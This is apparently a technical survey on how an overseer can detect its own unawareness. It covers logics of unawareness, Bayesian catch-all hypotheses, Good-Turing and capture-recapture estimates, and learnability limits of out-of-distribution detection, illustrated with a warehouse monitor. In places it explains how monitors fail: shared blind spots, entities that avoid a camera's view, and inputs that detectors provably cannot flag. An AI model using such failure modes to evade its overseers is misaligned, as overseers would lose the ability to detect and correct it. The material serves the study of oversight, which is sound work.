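
Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, accept the proof but deny that it establishes the headline claim. Some states in a model, which they call real states, describe situations that the modeller wants to make predictions about. Others only represent what an agent considers possible. For example, an economist modelling rational traders who doubt each other's rationality needs states with irrational traders, but doesn't predict that any trader will be irrational. Theorem 1 requires the three axioms to hold at both kinds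 of state, but Fritz and Lederman argue that the case for the axioms covers only real states.

If the axioms have to hold only at real states, unawareness is possible again. Fritz and Lederman prove this with a three-state counterexample, and a version of it works with Watson's states. In this version, *c* is the only real state, and what Watson considers possible at each state is unchanged. At *a* and *c* he is unaware of exactly the events that contain *a* but not *b*, and at *b* he is aware of everything. So at *c* he is unaware of the human intruder, {*a*}. His unawareness of the intruder is the event {*a*, *c*}, which also contains *a* but not *b*, so he is unaware of that too. He doesn't know {*a*, *c*} at *c*, because he considers *b* possible there. Plausibility holds at *c* by the same calculation as in the table. The axioms fail at *a*, where Watson knows that he is unaware of the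 intruder, but *a* is not a real state and is used only to describe his state of mind at *c*.

Fritz and Lederman also prove a triviality result of their own, whose assumptions need to hold at only one state. Suppose that an agent aware of "not E" is aware of E, and that an agent aware of "E and F" is aware of each. Any event E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so an agent aware of E is aware of Ω. Ω is the same set as "not ∅", so the agent is also aware of the impossible event ∅. And ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F" for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event.

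They escape this result by rejecting the second assumption for agents that lack concepts. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" is impossible, and so is "there is a black hole and there is no black hole". Both correspond to the empty set, so someone who lacks the concept of a black hole can still conceive of that set by thinking about sheep. The assumption may hold for sentences, since it is hard to understand "E and F" without understanding F.

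*A partial-state space model of unawareness* applies the same distinction to line 2 of the proof. A student can be aware of the number 12 without being aware of some huge number from which one could compute it. Likewise, an agent can know the trivial event Ω without having thought of drones, even though an analyst could also describe Ω as "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware of drones". The paper therefore drops the second half of plausibility where "the agent doesn't know E" is true at every state. This slightly weaker axiom allows non-trivial unawareness. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) proposes a different knowledge operator as another repair within the standard state space.

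The partial-state paper also constructs two agents that know and believe exactly the same things, although one is unaware of an event and the other is aware of it but undecided. In that model, a complete record of what an overseer knows and believes wouldn't show whether the overseer lacked the concept of a drone or merely had no information about drones.

### A lattice of state spaces

Dekel and colleagues instead suggested giving up the assumption that every statement is true or false at every state. In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper built a widely used model along these lines. It has many state spaces rather than one, ordered in a lattice from the poorest vocabulary to the richest.

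Suppose the richest space for the warehouse describes whether R4 is in aisle 4 and whether a drone is above it, so it has four states. A poorer space describes only R4 and has two states. A projection maps each rich state to a poor one by deleting the part about the drone. If R4 is in the aisle with a drone above it, the true state is in the richest space, but an overseer without the concept of a drone considers only the poor state "R4 is in aisle 4" possible. In that state, "there is a drone" is neither true nor false.

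*Two models of unawareness* (Board, Chung and Schipper, 2009) lists the properties of this model, which include all three axioms and necessitation. The proof of Theorem 1 fails at line 3. In this model, "The overseer doesn't know that it is unaware of drones" holds only at states whose vocabulary includes drones, so it is no longer the same event as Ω. An overseer that is unaware of drones doesn't know this smaller event, and the chain of inclusions ends with U(E) ⊆ U(E), which is trivially true.

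The analyst can see the richer spaces in the lattice, but nothing in the overseer's own poorer space indicates that a richer one exists.

### Knowing that there is something

Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo wanted a logic in which an agent could know that it lacks something. In one of their examples, a family doctor refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient but that he himself is unaware of. He can't say what those things are, because he would have to be aware of them to do so.

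Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, start from an older logic by Ronald Fagin and Halpern, which gives each agent a set of sentences that it is aware of. An agent implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state the agent considers possible. It explicitly knows the sentence, written X, if it is also aware of it. Halpern and Rêgo add variables that range over sentences, so that the logic can express the doctor's position:

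X ∃*x* ¬A*x*

In words, the agent explicitly knows that there is some sentence *x* that it isn't aware of, but it need not know which one. Moving the quantifier to the front gives ∃*x* X¬A*x*, which means that there is a particular sentence that the agent knows it is unaware of.

An agent can know that it is unaware of something without there being any particular thing that it knows it is unaware of, because the missing thing can differ from one possible state to the next. A four-state example from Fritz and Lederman proves this. State 1 is the real one, and there the agent considers all four states possible but lacks any concept that separates any two of states 2, 3 and 4. At state 2 it can't separate 3 from 4, at state 3 it can't separate 2 from 4, and at state 4 it can't separate 2 from 3. The agent is therefore unaware of something at every state it considers possible, so at state 1 it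 knows that it is unaware of something.

Now suppose there were also a particular event that the agent knew it was unaware of. That event would have to separate states 2, 3 and 4 from one another. But each state is either in an event or outside it, so at least two of the three must be on the same side, and no such event exists.

The added expressive power makes validity harder to compute. Halpern and Rêgo prove that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of their logic, whether it is valid. A program can list the valid sentences one after another, but if a sentence isn't valid, the program may search for it forever. An overseer that reasoned in the full logic would need a time limit on its searches.

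### Doubt about one's own completeness

In the 2006 logic, under the usual assumptions about knowledge and awareness, an agent could never be unsure whether it was aware of everything. The logic's inventors and, independently, Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung pointed out this flaw.

In this logic, an overseer that lacked a concept would always know that it lacked one, which would make detection trivial. This is because every state uses the same language. Suppose the language has terms for R1 to R11 and the overseer is aware of only the first ten. By a standard assumption, agents know what they are aware of, so the overseer is aware of the same ten terms in every state it considers possible. The language also includes the eleventh term in all of those states, so "There is something I am unaware of" is true in all of them, and the overseer knows it. If the language had only ten terms, the overseer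 would know that it was aware of everything.

*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) solves this by letting the language vary from state to state. The overseer can then consider two states possible, one whose language has terms for ten robots and one whose language has an extra term. It is aware of everything in the first state but not in the second, so it doesn't know whether its concepts are complete.

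The extra term is only a label. The overseer doesn't know what it stands for, and swapping it for another unfamiliar label wouldn't change what the overseer knows. But the number of labels can be informative, since a state with two unfamiliar labels differs from a state with one, so an overseer can suspect that exactly two things are missing. It can also know that another agent knows a fact the overseer can't formulate, for example that the building's fire-safety system is tracking something the overseer has no term for.

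Halpern and Rêgo observe that such partial information can accumulate until people can describe the unknown thing well enough to name it. Their logic can express an agent's suspicion that it is unaware of something, but they leave the process of adding a name to the language for later work.

### Missing objects instead of missing sentences

In the logics discussed so far, agents are unaware of sentences or events. *Object-Based Unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2007) develops a logic in which agents are unaware of objects, which better fits the case of a robot missing from the overseer's model.

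The model in *Object-based unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2021) has a set of states and a set of objects. At each state, the agent considers some states possible and is aware of some objects. An event pairs the set of states where it holds, called its reference, with the set of objects its description mentions, called its sense. "R4 is in aisle 4" and "R4 is in aisle 4, and R11 either is or isn't there" hold in the same states, but the second also mentions R11. An agent is aware of an event if it is aware of every object mentioned, so an overseer whose register stops at R10 is aware of the first event but unaware of the second. Board and Chung verify that agents in this model satisfy the introspection axioms usually required of unawareness.

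A sentence such as "something is in aisle 4" doesn't name any object, so the overseer can consider it, and even know that it is true, while being unaware of R11.

Suppose tracking data place R1 to R10 outside aisle 4, so that the only open question is whether R11 is in it. Board and colleagues discuss an agent in this position, who is unaware of the one object that might have a certain property. They describe three ways to model what the agent believes, which in the warehouse come out as follows:

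| States the overseer considers possible | Its belief about aisle 4 | If R11 is there | If R11 isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without R11 in the aisle | It may or may not be empty | undecided | undecided |
| Only without | It is empty | wrong | right |
| Only with | Something is there | right | wrong |

The second row has the same effect as domain closure, the assumption that the register contains every robot. The third row describes an overseer that knows an aisle is occupied but can't say by what, at least when R11 is there. Board and colleagues write that none of the three seems more appropriate than the others without a specific context in mind.

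The full model also lets the set of existing objects vary between states, so it can represent an agent's doubt about whether it is aware of everything. For example, the robots are R1 to R10 in one state and R1 to R11 in another. An overseer that considers both states possible is unsure whether it is aware of every robot.

The model fits missing individuals better than missing kinds. An agent's awareness of a sentence depends only on the objects the sentence names, so the agent understands every property in the language. An overseer modelled this way could wonder whether something in the building flies, even if its designer had never thought of flight. Halpern and Rêgo's version fits better for the delivery drone, or for a missing variable such as temperature, because an agent in that version can lack the term itself.

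### What would justify the suspicion

In all of these logics, someone outside the agent specifies which states the agent considers possible, and the agent's knowledge follows from that list. The logics show that an overseer can know that something is missing, but not what it is, without contradiction. They contain no rule for when an observation justifies the overseer in removing a state from the list.

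The power meter reads 22 kW when the register predicts 20 kW. To know that something unlisted is drawing power, the overseer has to rule out every state in which the register is complete. Switching off the ten listed robots can rule out a meter that reads 10% too high. It can't rule out one that always reads 2 kW too high, but a technician can test for that by fitting a second meter. If 2 kW remains after both tests, every state not yet ruled out contains an unlisted load. The overseer then knows that something is missing from the register, but not whether it is a robot or a heater. How far to trust the second meter depends on how reliable it is, which can't be settled by logic alone.

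Evidence can also come from another agent, as it does for the family doctor, or from a count, as when a gate records eleven robots entering a building whose register lists ten. An overseer's past omissions are evidence too, but the overseer needs statistics to turn them into a probability that something is missing now.

Knowing only that something is missing is also not enough to act on. Every model omits something, so an overseer could claim this at any time and be right, but it would have no reason to act in one place rather than another. The claim becomes useful when it is restricted to a place, a quantity or a purpose. An overseer that knows an unlisted object is in aisle 4 can close that aisle, and one that knows an unlisted load is drawing 2 kW from a particular circuit can cut power to that circuit.

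## Estimating how much has not been seen

The logics of awareness let an agent suspect that its concepts are incomplete, but they don't quantify that suspicion. Statisticians have two main ways to do so. They can reserve some probability in advance for possibilities nobody has listed, or estimate how much is still unseen from how often new things have turned up so far.

### Why certainty about a list is permanent

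An overseer that is certain its list of hypotheses is complete will stay certain whatever it observes. Let L be the statement that the truth is on the list, so that P(L) = 1 and P(not L) = 0. After evidence E, the probability that the list is incomplete is

P(not L | E) = P(E and not L) / P(E)

"E and not L" can't be more probable than "not L", so the numerator is zero. If every listed hypothesis rules E out, P(E) is zero as well and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

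Setting P(L) = 1 assumes realizability, which some safety guarantees for AI systems depend on. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, argue that standard Bayesian reasoning takes realizability for granted. They identify each hypothesis with the probabilities it gives to possible observations, so realizability holds if the true probabilities belong to some hypothesis on the list. This version concerns only the data an overseer receives. For example, if an eleventh robot runs on its own battery, hypotheses about ten robots can still give the right probabilities for the power meter's readings.

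Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, in a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, in a careless one. If she started at even odds, the probability that the kitchen is careful is now about 3 in 10 million.

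The inspector then realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she had given contamination a prior probability of 1% and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen, its probability would now be 98%. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines when a calculation can safely leave out implausible rivals. The inspector can't leave out contamination, because even with a 1% prior it accounts for nearly all of the probability of her results. But contamination was never on her list, so the standard framework gives it a probability of zero, and no number of positive tests will raise it.

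### A hypothesis called "something else"

An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended this in 1970 to help scientists keep an open mind, and suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior.

Statisticians had already argued about this idea in a debate published in 1962 and transcribed in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Leonard Savage proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". His example was measuring the melting point of californium, which assumes that the metal melts and overlooks the possibility that it turns straight into gas. George Barnard objected that a hypothesis has to supply probabilities for the data, and that nobody can say how likely a penny is to land heads given "something else". Savage conceded that such probabilities are likely to be vague.

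The inspector's conclusion depends heavily on how likely her results are under the catch-all. Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior of 1%. If it makes five positives certain, its probability rises to 98%. If it gives them a probability of one in a million, its own probability falls to 0.006%. Treating all 32 possible sequences of five results as equally likely under the catch-all gives 66%, but that choice is arbitrary. The problem is worse for a power meter, because the result also depends on the assumed range of readings. Spreading the catch-all's predictions evenly over 0 to 100 kW makes a reading near 22 kW ten times as likely as spreading them over 0 to 1,000 kW.

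Dennis Lindley replied to Barnard that posterior probabilities are always conditional on nothing new turning up. Barnard answered that probabilities conditional on different lists are then not comparable. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. In their version, the catch-all has a positive prior of unknown size and an unknown likelihood. Both unknowns cancel when the inspector compares two listed hypotheses, so she can say that the five positives favour a careless kitchen over a careful one by 3.2 million to one, but not how probable either is outright.

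In this approach, a new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all hypothesis, and the ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. The decision to look for a new hypothesis is outside the theory, although evidence with a very low probability under every listed hypothesis may prompt it. That probability has to be low compared with what the hypotheses led the inspector to expect, since any exact sequence of a hundred test results is improbable.

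### Updating on a newly discovered possibility

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reached a similar rule by a different route. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, asked how a rational agent's beliefs should change when it becomes aware of something new. Ordinary updating removes possibilities and rescales what is left. Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. If π₀ gives the agent's probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them afterwards, then for any two events A and B that it could already describe,

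π₁(A) / π₁(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B)

The agent in that theory believes at every stage that it now knows of everything, however often it has been wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) removes this flaw by adding an outcome *x*, meaning "none of the above". In its example, each of two medicines may succeed, fail or result in *x*, which gives nine combinations. The agent can fully describe only the four without *x*. If the agent discovers a third concrete outcome, there are sixteen combinations and it can fully describe nine.

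Suppose a technician in the warehouse is about to inspect the circuit with the unexplained 2 kW draw. The overseer expects the technician to find an unlisted robot, a heater or neither. It then learns that delivery drones sometimes recharge in the building.

| What the inspection will find | Before | After, equally ignorant | After, less ignorant | After, more ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted robot | 60% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
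| Heater | 30% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Drone charger | not considered | 15% | 6% | 20% |
| None of the above | 10% | 10% | 4% | 20% |

All three revisions keep the robot twice as probable as the heater, so the rule permits all of them. Karni and Vierø regard this flexibility as realistic. Each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure suggested that biologists had more to learn than they had thought. But the theory doesn't determine whether "none of the above" should be 4% or 20%. Karni and Vierø derive the agent's probabilities from the bets it would accept, so the numbers describe the agent's opinion, which may be badly wrong.

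A discovery often also brings ordinary evidence. For example, a photograph that shows a drone plugged into the circuit and no heater should make the drone more probable and shift the odds between robot and heater. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalizes the rule so that an agent can add possibilities and update on evidence in one step.

The reserved probability can also depend on experience. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an agent that can't name the kinds it hasn't met but can still bet that the next one will be new. Under certain symmetry conditions on its preferences, after T observations of *k* different kinds its probabilities must have this form:

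P(next is new) = (α*k* + θ) / (T + θ)

P(next is a particular kind seen *m* times) = (*m* − α) / (T + θ)

The number θ sets how strongly the agent expects novelty at first, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much each past novelty raises that expectation. Augustus De Morgan's 1838 rule has α = 0 and θ = 1. After 200 observations covering 40 kinds, it gives a probability of 1/201, or 0.5%, that the next observation will be of a new kind. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability is 21/201, or about 10%. Both rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism, so someone still has to choose α and θ, and here the choice changes the probability by a factor of 21.

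### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to use existing observations to estimate how much has not been seen. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), their method dates from codebreaking work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and geneticists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

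Suppose a camera at the loading bay has logged 200 vehicles of 40 kinds, and six of those kinds appear exactly once. The missing mass is then the chance that vehicle 201 is of a new kind. The derivation assumes that sightings are independent and that the probabilities stay the same throughout:

1. Imagine the log with vehicle 201 added. Any of the 201 sightings could equally well have come last.
2. The last vehicle is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once among the 201.
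3. The probability that it is new is therefore the expected number of kinds appearing once among 201 sightings, divided by 201.
4. The overseer has only 200 sightings, so it uses the count from those and divides by 200.

The result is 6/200, or 3%. Step 3 is the identity E[M(*n*)] = E[K₁(*n* + 1)] / (*n* + 1), where M(*n*) is the missing mass after *n* sightings and K₁(*n* + 1) is the number of kinds that appear once in *n* + 1 sightings. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) traces this identity to Good and Turing. The estimate needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

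Leaving out one sighting at a time and checking whether that vehicle's kind still appears among the other 199 gives the same figure. The kind still appears for 194 vehicles and doesn't for six. The estimate therefore describes a log one sighting shorter than the real one, so on average it is slightly too high, by less than 1/*n*. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the leave-one-out method to cases where a new observation merely resembles an old one. That would suit camera images, where the lines between kinds are blurred, but the paper's new error bounds cover resemblance to things already seen, not the missing mass.

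An estimate of 3% from 200 sightings is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the worst-case mean squared error as at most 0.617/*n*, which for 200 sightings means a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points. Reducing that limit to one point takes about 6,200 sightings. The missing mass itself also varies from one log to another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound of e^(−ε²*n*) on the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε. With 200 sightings, the chance of a 15-point excess is at most about 1%.

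The probability missing from a log doesn't determine how many kinds are missing. If a log's 40 kinds of vehicle covered 97% of the probability and all kinds were equally common, there would be 40/0.97, or about 41, in all. But the missing 3% could also consist of thirty kinds with a probability of 0.1% each. A kind that accounts for one vehicle in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the missing probability, though a log of 200 vehicles will lack it 98% of the time. If that kind is a tanker carrying explosives, the 3% is a poor guide to the danger because it reflects how often unseen kinds appear, not how much harm they can do.

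### Two sweeps

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the number of devices on a network.

Suppose one scan of a building finds 40 devices and another finds 50, with 25 in both. The later scan found 25 of the 40 devices already known, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all devices, its 50 finds are 62.5% of the total, so the total is 80:

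N = (40 × 50) / 25 = 80

The two scans found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different devices, which leaves an estimated 15 unseen. The overseer doesn't know where these are or what they do, but the estimate gives it a reason to keep looking and an idea of when to stop.

### Counting the gaps in Wikidata

Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, applied these ideas to Wikidata, a public database that volunteers and automated scripts maintain, to estimate whether it listed every member of a class, such as every volcano. Such an estimate could test a declaration that part of a database is complete, which is what justifies closed-world reasoning about that part.

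They treated edits as accidental sightings. An edit recording that a painting hangs in a certain city counts as a sighting of both the painting and the city. They divided the edit history up to October 2018 into 30-day periods and counted each item at most once per period, which gave 370 million observations from 161 million edits. They found outside sources for the true size of eight classes, though they describe the figure for mountains as only suggestive.

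Their simplest estimator assumes that editors are equally likely to mention every item, and divides the number of items listed by the Good–Turing estimate of the share covered. Another estimator, Chao92, adds a correction for unequal chances. The table compares the true shortfall with the shortfall each one estimated over roughly the last four months of data, all as percentages of the number listed.

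| Class | True number | Listed | True shortfall | Equal chances | Chao92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game consoles | 184 | 144 | 28% | 4% | 101% |
| Volcanoes | 1,500 | 1,273 | 18% | 7% | 23% |
| Skyscrapers | 4,669 | 4,222 | 11% | 11% | 26% |
| Hospitals | 12,090 | 10,215 | 18% | 8% | 11% |
| Mountains | 1,000,809 | 444,222 | 125% | 33% | 44% |
| Czech municipalities | 6,258 | 6,256 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
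| Cathedrals in Mexico | 93 | 63 | 48% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Paintings by Van Gogh | 864 | 848 | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The equal-chances estimate is well below the true count for six of the eight classes. Chao92 gives higher estimates, sometimes far too high, as with the consoles. The Mexican cathedrals are the most worrying case for an overseer. Editors had mentioned the 63 listed cathedrals 387 times, or about six times each, so hardly any appeared just once and the class looked nearly complete, even though a third of the cathedrals were missing.

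Luggen and colleagues recommend two other estimators for the size of incomplete classes. One adds nearly one unseen item for every item that appeared in only one period. The other caps the number of such items, because a bulk import can create thousands of them at once and make a class look less complete than it is. When the true count is unknown, they also suggest looking for incomplete classes by measuring the gap between the estimate and the number of items listed. By that measure, red telephone boxes looked incomplete, while the communes of France looked complete.

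### Which way the estimates err

Both methods work only if the process that produced the sightings could also have detected the missing things. Suppose the building also contains 20 devices that never transmit, and both scans listen for radio signals. The scans still find 40 and 50 devices, with 25 in common, so the estimate is still 80. That is correct for the devices a radio scan can find, but the true total is 100.

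Unequal visibility also makes the estimate too low, though by less. Suppose there are 100 devices, and each scan has an 80% chance of finding each device in one half and a 20% chance of finding each device in the other. Each scan finds about 50 devices, and about 34 appear in both, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The overlap is large because both scans mostly find the same conspicuous devices, but the overseer wrongly takes it as evidence that each scan found most of the devices.

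Other failures make the estimate too high. If five of the 25 devices found in both scans change their identifiers between scans, the overlap drops to 20 and the estimate rises to 100. The estimate is also too high when the scans concentrate on different floors or when devices leave or arrive between scans. Luggen and colleagues restrict their method to classes with a fixed membership partly for this reason.

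The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the log records repeats. If the camera records every vehicle twice, on entry and on exit, then no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, however many kinds are missing. Misread number plates or labels raise the estimate, since each misreading looks like a kind seen once. Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent observations is unrealistic in many applications, such as text, where each word depends on the ones before it.

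Even with perfect records, 3% is the probability that the next sighting will be of a new kind. It does not account for entities the camera never sees, such as a drone that always flies above its view or an intruder who knows where it points and avoids it.

If the estimated total is too high, the overseer wastes some effort searching. Blind spots that every sweep shares are more dangerous, because they lower the estimate and make the overseer more likely to stop. A search that doesn't depend on the same signal can partly check for them. Suppose a technician walks through the building and finds 20 devices by eye. If the estimate of 80 is right, the scans' list of 65 should include about 81% of them, or 16. If it includes only 10, the list covers about half of what a person can see, and the total is nearer 130. Both the scans and the technician would still miss devices inside the walls.

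### Theories that nobody has thought of

Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated every rival they could think of. This is sound only if the truth was among the theories they considered, which is realizability again. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that in the past it frequently wasn't, and he called the theories scientists had missed "unconceived alternatives". Darwin, for instance, thought that particles from all over a parent's body collected in the reproductive organs and passed to the offspring. According to Stanford, he never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, although that idea fitted his evidence just as well and later biologists adopted it. If able scientists have repeatedly missed such alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

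One reply is that a failed search for rivals is evidence that there are none. Suppose a scientist is 50% confident that a theory has no serious rival, and a search would find an existing rival 40% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the scientist's confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. If the search would find a rival only 5% of the time, it should rise to just 51%. The reply is valid, but its strength depends on how good people are at thinking of alternatives, and Stanford's cases suggest they have often been bad at it.

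Defenders of current science add that far more people are now searching and have better instruments. Stanford has responded that peer review and large, expensive projects discourage scientists from pursuing unusual ideas. A thousand researchers with the same training may all miss the same things, as a thousand radio scans of the same building would.

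## When detection of unfamiliar inputs can be learned

The Good–Turing estimate requires that the overseer can tell whether a vehicle at the loading bay is of a new kind. If the overseer is judging from a camera image, it has to learn how to do this, often from images of familiar vehicles alone. Learning theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which this is possible.

### The learning problem

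A learner receives samples from a familiar distribution, D_in. After training, it meets a mixture of inputs in which a share α comes from an unfamiliar distribution, D_out, that it has never sampled. It has to produce a rule *h* that accepts familiar inputs and flags unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, score a rule by its risk:

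R(*h*) = (1 − α) R_in(*h*) + α R_out(*h*)

If every mistake has a loss of 1, R_in is the false alarm rate and R_out is the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the rule accepts. Suppose 10% of inputs are unfamiliar. A rule with a 5% false alarm rate and a 40% miss rate has a risk of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.085. A rule that accepts everything has a risk of only 0.1, so a low risk doesn't guarantee a useful detector when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

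A pair of distributions (D_in, D_out) is called a domain. The learner knows a set of possible domains but not which one is real. Detection is learnable for that set if some algorithm, given *n* samples *S* from D_in, produces a rule A(*S*) that satisfies

E[R(A(*S*))] − inf R(*h*) ≤ ε(*n*)

for every domain in the set, where ε(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Here inf R(*h*) is the lowest risk that any rule in the learner's class can reach. Learnability therefore means doing about as well as the best available rule, which may itself be poor.

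Ordinary classification meets this standard for every possible distribution if the class of rules is simple enough. Simplicity is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. That guarantee requires training examples from both groups, but here the learner sees only familiar inputs.

### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

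Fang and colleagues prove that if every domain is possible, detection isn't learnable with any class of rules that gives the learner a choice about what to flag. The obstacle is that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap, so the same input could come from either.

Suppose an eleventh robot, R11, is the same make as the ten listed robots, so pictures of it follow the same distribution as pictures of the others. Accepting every picture has a risk of α, and flagging every picture has a risk of 1 − α. Accepting is therefore better if α is 0.1, and flagging is better if α is 0.9. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so the learner has no basis for choosing.

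The proof uses the necessary condition that the lowest possible risk equals (1 − α) times the lowest false alarm rate plus α times the lowest miss rate. This holds only if a single rule can get arbitrarily close to both lowest rates. With R11, both lowest rates are zero, but different rules achieve them, and the lowest risk at α = 0.1 is 0.1. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that overlap doesn't always prevent learnability when the learner knows α. Such a learner could pick the better policy, but at α = 0.1 that policy is to accept every picture of R11.

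Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Suppose half of the familiar pictures are dark and half are bright. One possible intruder appears only in dark pictures and another only in bright ones. If the learner ranks dark pictures as stranger than bright ones, its AUROC is 0.75 against the first intruder and 0.25 against the second. The opposite ranking swaps the scores. The two scores add up to 1 for any ranking by brightness, so the learner can't approach 0.75 against both.

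### When they never overlap

Suppose no input can come from both distributions, meaning that their supports (roughly, the sets of values that can occur) are disjoint. Fang and colleagues show that detection can still be unlearnable if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension.

For example, suppose familiar robots draw either 1 kW or 3 kW, equally often, and an unfamiliar one draws 2 kW. If each rule accepts a single range of readings, the learner can accept 1 to 3 kW and miss every unfamiliar robot, or accept only one of the familiar readings and raise false alarms on half of the familiar robots. The better choice again depends on α. A rule that accepted two separate ranges would solve this case, but other cases need three ranges or even a thousand.

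Fixed-size neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, some network size makes detection learnable on non-overlapping domains if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

A finite number of possible inputs helps because it limits false alarms. A rule that accepts only inputs it has already seen never misses an unfamiliar one, and its false alarm rate is the missing mass. With *m* possible inputs and *n* samples, that rate averages at most about *m*/(2.7*n*), or 3.7% for 100 possible meter readings and 1,000 samples. The number of possible digital images is also finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this bound has no practical value for them.

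Garov and Chaudhuri remove the limit on the class of rules and let the learner use any rule at all. Disjoint supports are still not enough. Their proof compares two worlds:

1. In the first world, familiar inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1. The learner stops after M samples.
2. In the second world, familiar inputs avoid a tiny interval of width ε, and every unfamiliar input is a single point *y* inside it.
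3. The M samples from the first world all miss the interval with probability at least 1 − Mε. For a small enough ε, the learner almost always sees the same samples in both worlds.
4. Let *p* be the probability that the learner accepts *y*. Its risk in the second world is at least α*p*.
5. The point *y* could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the learner accepts a typical point with probability *p*, its risk in the first world is at least (1 − α)(1 − *p*).
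6. The larger of these two risks is smallest when *p* = 1 − α, and both then equal α(1 − α).

So every learner has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) in some domain. At α = 0.1 this bound is 0.09, slightly below the 0.1 risk of never flagging anything.

The result also refutes a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work. They had proposed that detection is learnable if the class of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification and contains, for each domain, a rule that does well on both kinds of error. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses a class with a VC dimension of only 1, in which each rule accepts every point from 0 to 1 except one.

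These worst-case theorems show that each learner fails on at least one domain, but it may still do well on many ordinary ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors work reasonably well because real data have helpful properties, and that an average-case theory might be more favourable.

### A rule that never misses

If the learner knows more about the possible domains, it can use what Garov and Chaudhuri call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It considers every domain that could have produced its samples *S*, and accepts an input only if that input is outside the unfamiliar support in all of them:

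B(*S*) = the intersection of the complements of supp(D_out), over all possible domains with *S* ⊆ supp(D_in)

If the real domain is among those considered, the rule never accepts an unfamiliar input. Any rule that accepted more inputs would risk accepting an unfamiliar one in some domain that fits the samples.

Suppose the inputs are speeds in metres per second, and the learner has seen familiar robots at 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0. The designer guarantees that every unfamiliar speed differs from every familiar speed by more than 0.5.

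- The sample at 1.0 rules out unfamiliar inputs from 0.5 to 1.5.
- The sample at 1.4 rules them out from 0.9 to 1.9.
- The sample at 3.0 rules them out from 2.5 to 3.5.

The rule therefore accepts speeds from 0.5 to 1.9 and from 2.5 to 3.5. It flags 2.2, which is 0.8 from the nearest sample on either side. A familiar robot might well travel at 2.2, so this could be a false alarm, but the samples and the guarantee don't rule out an unfamiliar robot. If a later training sample were at 2.2, the rule would accept every speed from 0.5 to 3.5.

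The same three samples support very different rules under other assumptions:

| What the designer guarantees | Speeds the rule accepts | At 2.2 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | exactly 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0 | flags | flags |
| A gap of more than 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 and 2.5 to 3.5 | flags | accepts |
| No overlap, and familiar speeds form one unbroken range | 1.0 to 3.0 | accepts | flags |
| A gap of more than 0.5 and one unbroken range | 0.5 to 3.5 | accepts | accepts |

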